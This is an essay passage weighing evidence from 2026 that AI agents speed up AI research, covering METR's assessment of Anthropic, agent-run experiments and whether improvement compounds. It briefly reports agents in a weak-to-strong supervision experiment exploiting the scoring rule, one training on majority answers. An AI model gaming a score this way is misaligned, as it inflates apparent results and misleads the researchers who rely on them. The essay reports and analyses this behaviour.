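METR points out weaknesses in its own estimate. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed a majority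 of the evidence it relied on most. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Still, METR had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, and it publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the report "overall understates" the acceleration. A factor of 1.7 in October doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement, but it is close enough to 2 that the statement offered little reassurance.

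### Where agents supplied the ideas

These figures mostly measure speed. Anthropic's best evidence that agents can also have research ideas comes from an experiment it published in April 2026 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers train the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and hope it does better than the weak model.

Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A training method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week, equivalent to a score of 64.6% in this example. Agents running on Claude recovered 97%, equivalent to a score of 79.4%. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80%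 of its own code* describes nine agents working in parallel, with a forum for posting results.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people did, and used about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, which some agents exploited. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and had the strong model learn from that answer instead of from its weak teacher. The best method didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. So the agents had ideas, and at least one worked very well on the test, but it's less clear that they found out something general about supervising stronger models.

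In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on problems that had no score to optimize. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the papers judged the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

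Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering their own question, but the contrast with Anthropic's experiment is large. The agents found methods that people had missed when they could measure their progress, but they were poor at judging for themselves whether a result was interesting or convincing.

Anthropic tested that kind of judgement more directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. Claude saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, Claude's suggestion was better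 only about 20% of the time.

If every moment were one of these two kinds, over two-thirds of the researchers' choices would have to be detours for Mythos Preview to have the better suggestion more than half the time. That seems unlikely for skilled people, so on this evidence researchers should keep making these choices themselves, perhaps with Claude as a second opinion. The judge was also a Claude model and may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

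### Understanding or cheap trial?

A case from Anthropic shows how hard it can be to separate deliberate redesign from blind search. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. The job took about two hours instead of two or three days.

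Claude needed to know a good deal about computers to pick plausible settings and test them separately, but it learned the cause only from the tests. A human engineer would probably have done the same thing more slowly. Claude's approach shows a kind of real understanding that the random editor of the sorting routine lacks.

Predicting which changes will help before testing them is harder, and the agents don't seem much better at it than earlier systems. In Karpathy's longer run, only 20 of 700 changes lowered the loss. Not all the failures were bad predictions, because an agent may try a change mainly to learn from the result, and good changes get scarcer as a program improves. But an agent that could reliably predict which changes would help would have needed far fewer tries.

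Foresight matters more when each test takes more computing time. Seven hundred five-minute runs take only 58 hours on one chip, so foresight hardly matters there. Each small test for SmolLM3 took over 3,000 times as many chip-hours as one of these runs. The largest laboratories train far bigger models, so somebody there has to decide which few ideas are worth a large test. Yudkowsky thought it was worth thinking first in this situation, which is also where people still do best.

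Most of the measured gain seems to come from running trials faster and more cheaply. The agents' understanding matters mainly because it makes each experiment far more likely to be useful than a random edit. They write changes that run, notice oversights in the code and interpret error messages. Much of what human researchers do is arguably also competent trial and error, and the history of training recipes supports that view. If so, agents could automate most of AI research without ever understanding it much better than people do.

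### How strong is the feedback?

A research agent that helps train its own successor could start the chain of improvements that Yudkowsky compared to dominoes. The test for such a chain is whether each gain makes the next one arrive sooner. A doubled pace doesn't prove this, because the pace could then stay constant.

Whether AI research speeds up or slows down can depend on a small difference in how fast the problems get harder. Suppose each improvement makes research 10% faster, but the next one takes 15% more work because the easy ones are gone. Each improvement then takes about 4.5% longer than the one before, and after 20 improvements the wait is 2.4 times as long, even though AI speeds up the research more and more. If the next improvement takes only 5% more work, each takes about 4.5% less time than the one before, and after 20 the wait has fallen to 40% of its original length.

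The public part of METR's report fits a single growth rate to the year since October 2025, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but says it isn't confident because its view changed several times during the assessment.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, expects a weaker loop, which he calls "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that models now help build better models but argues that friction offsets much of the gain. Agents work best on narrow goals with a clear score, running more of them in parallel yields diminishing returns, and every idea must compete for limited computing power. Anthropic's growing queue of unreviewed code is an example of such friction.

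Anthropic takes a different view in *When AI builds itself*. It argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that agents do this work well. Even if agents lacked good research judgement, it says, each person would steer much more work than before. This is a persuasive argument for a higher level of productivity, but it doesn't show that the gains will keep compounding, because the amount of work a person can steer well also has a limit. Lambert's case has a similar gap, since he identifies sources of friction but doesn't measure how much they slow research. METR's figures suggest that this friction hadn't prevented a large speedup by October 2026.

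### The third epoch, or the fourth?

In Yudkowsky's third epoch, an AI may do much of the labour, but only the programmers' work leads to new kinds of improvement. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits this description. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the agent in Karpathy's run found repairs and better settings, and people choose the problems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

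There is also a decent case for the fourth epoch, in which the programmers are ahead of the AI only by degree, in skill or time. Claude's agents designed whole experiments on supervising stronger models. Claude also suggested a better next step about a fifth of the time even when the researcher had chosen well.

The fourth epoch also requires an AI that can trace the connection from the idea of intelligence down to its own source code. A research agent can explain why predicting text teaches a network useful skills and can then edit the training program, so it arguably meets the requirement for the code alone. But most of what makes the model intelligent is in its weights, and neither the agent nor anyone else can trace the connection down to them.

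One could even argue that AI development in 2026 belongs to the second epoch, in which improvement comes from search and steady gains take exponentially more computing. Scaling laws describe something close to this, and the laboratories still spend more on each generation of models. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the recent acceleration, but ordinary growth in compute still accounts for part of the underlying pace of progress.

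Yudkowsky put these features on separate scales, so an AI can be in different epochs at once. The third epoch is the best single match for 2026, because there is no public example of an agent's discovery making a new kind of improvement in AI systems possible. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report could include one. McCandlish's summary is evidence against that, but it also comes from Anthropic.

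### A better model is a better researcher

Research agents change almost everything in the training recipe, including code, settings, training methods and the infrastructure that runs experiments. They base their proposals on what the model has learned about programming and research, the results of earlier experiments, and people's instructions. When changes can be scored, they are kept or discarded based on their scores. Otherwise a person decides, and the results of Kirgis and colleagues suggest that human judgment is still necessary in these cases.

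The agents can often explain correctly why a fix worked, because they can isolate the cause of the problem. When they find a better setting or training method, they usually know little more than that the loss went down.

On the last of the five questions, research agents go further than the earlier systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the tools around an unchanged language model, and AlphaEvolve mostly reduced the computing needed to train its model. Anthropic's agents help produce new Claude models, which then replace them as researchers. Their speedup of the same piece of training code rose from 3 times to 52 times in under a year. People and additional computing also contributed, but the improver has become better at improving, which is what Yudkowsky meant by strong self-improvement.
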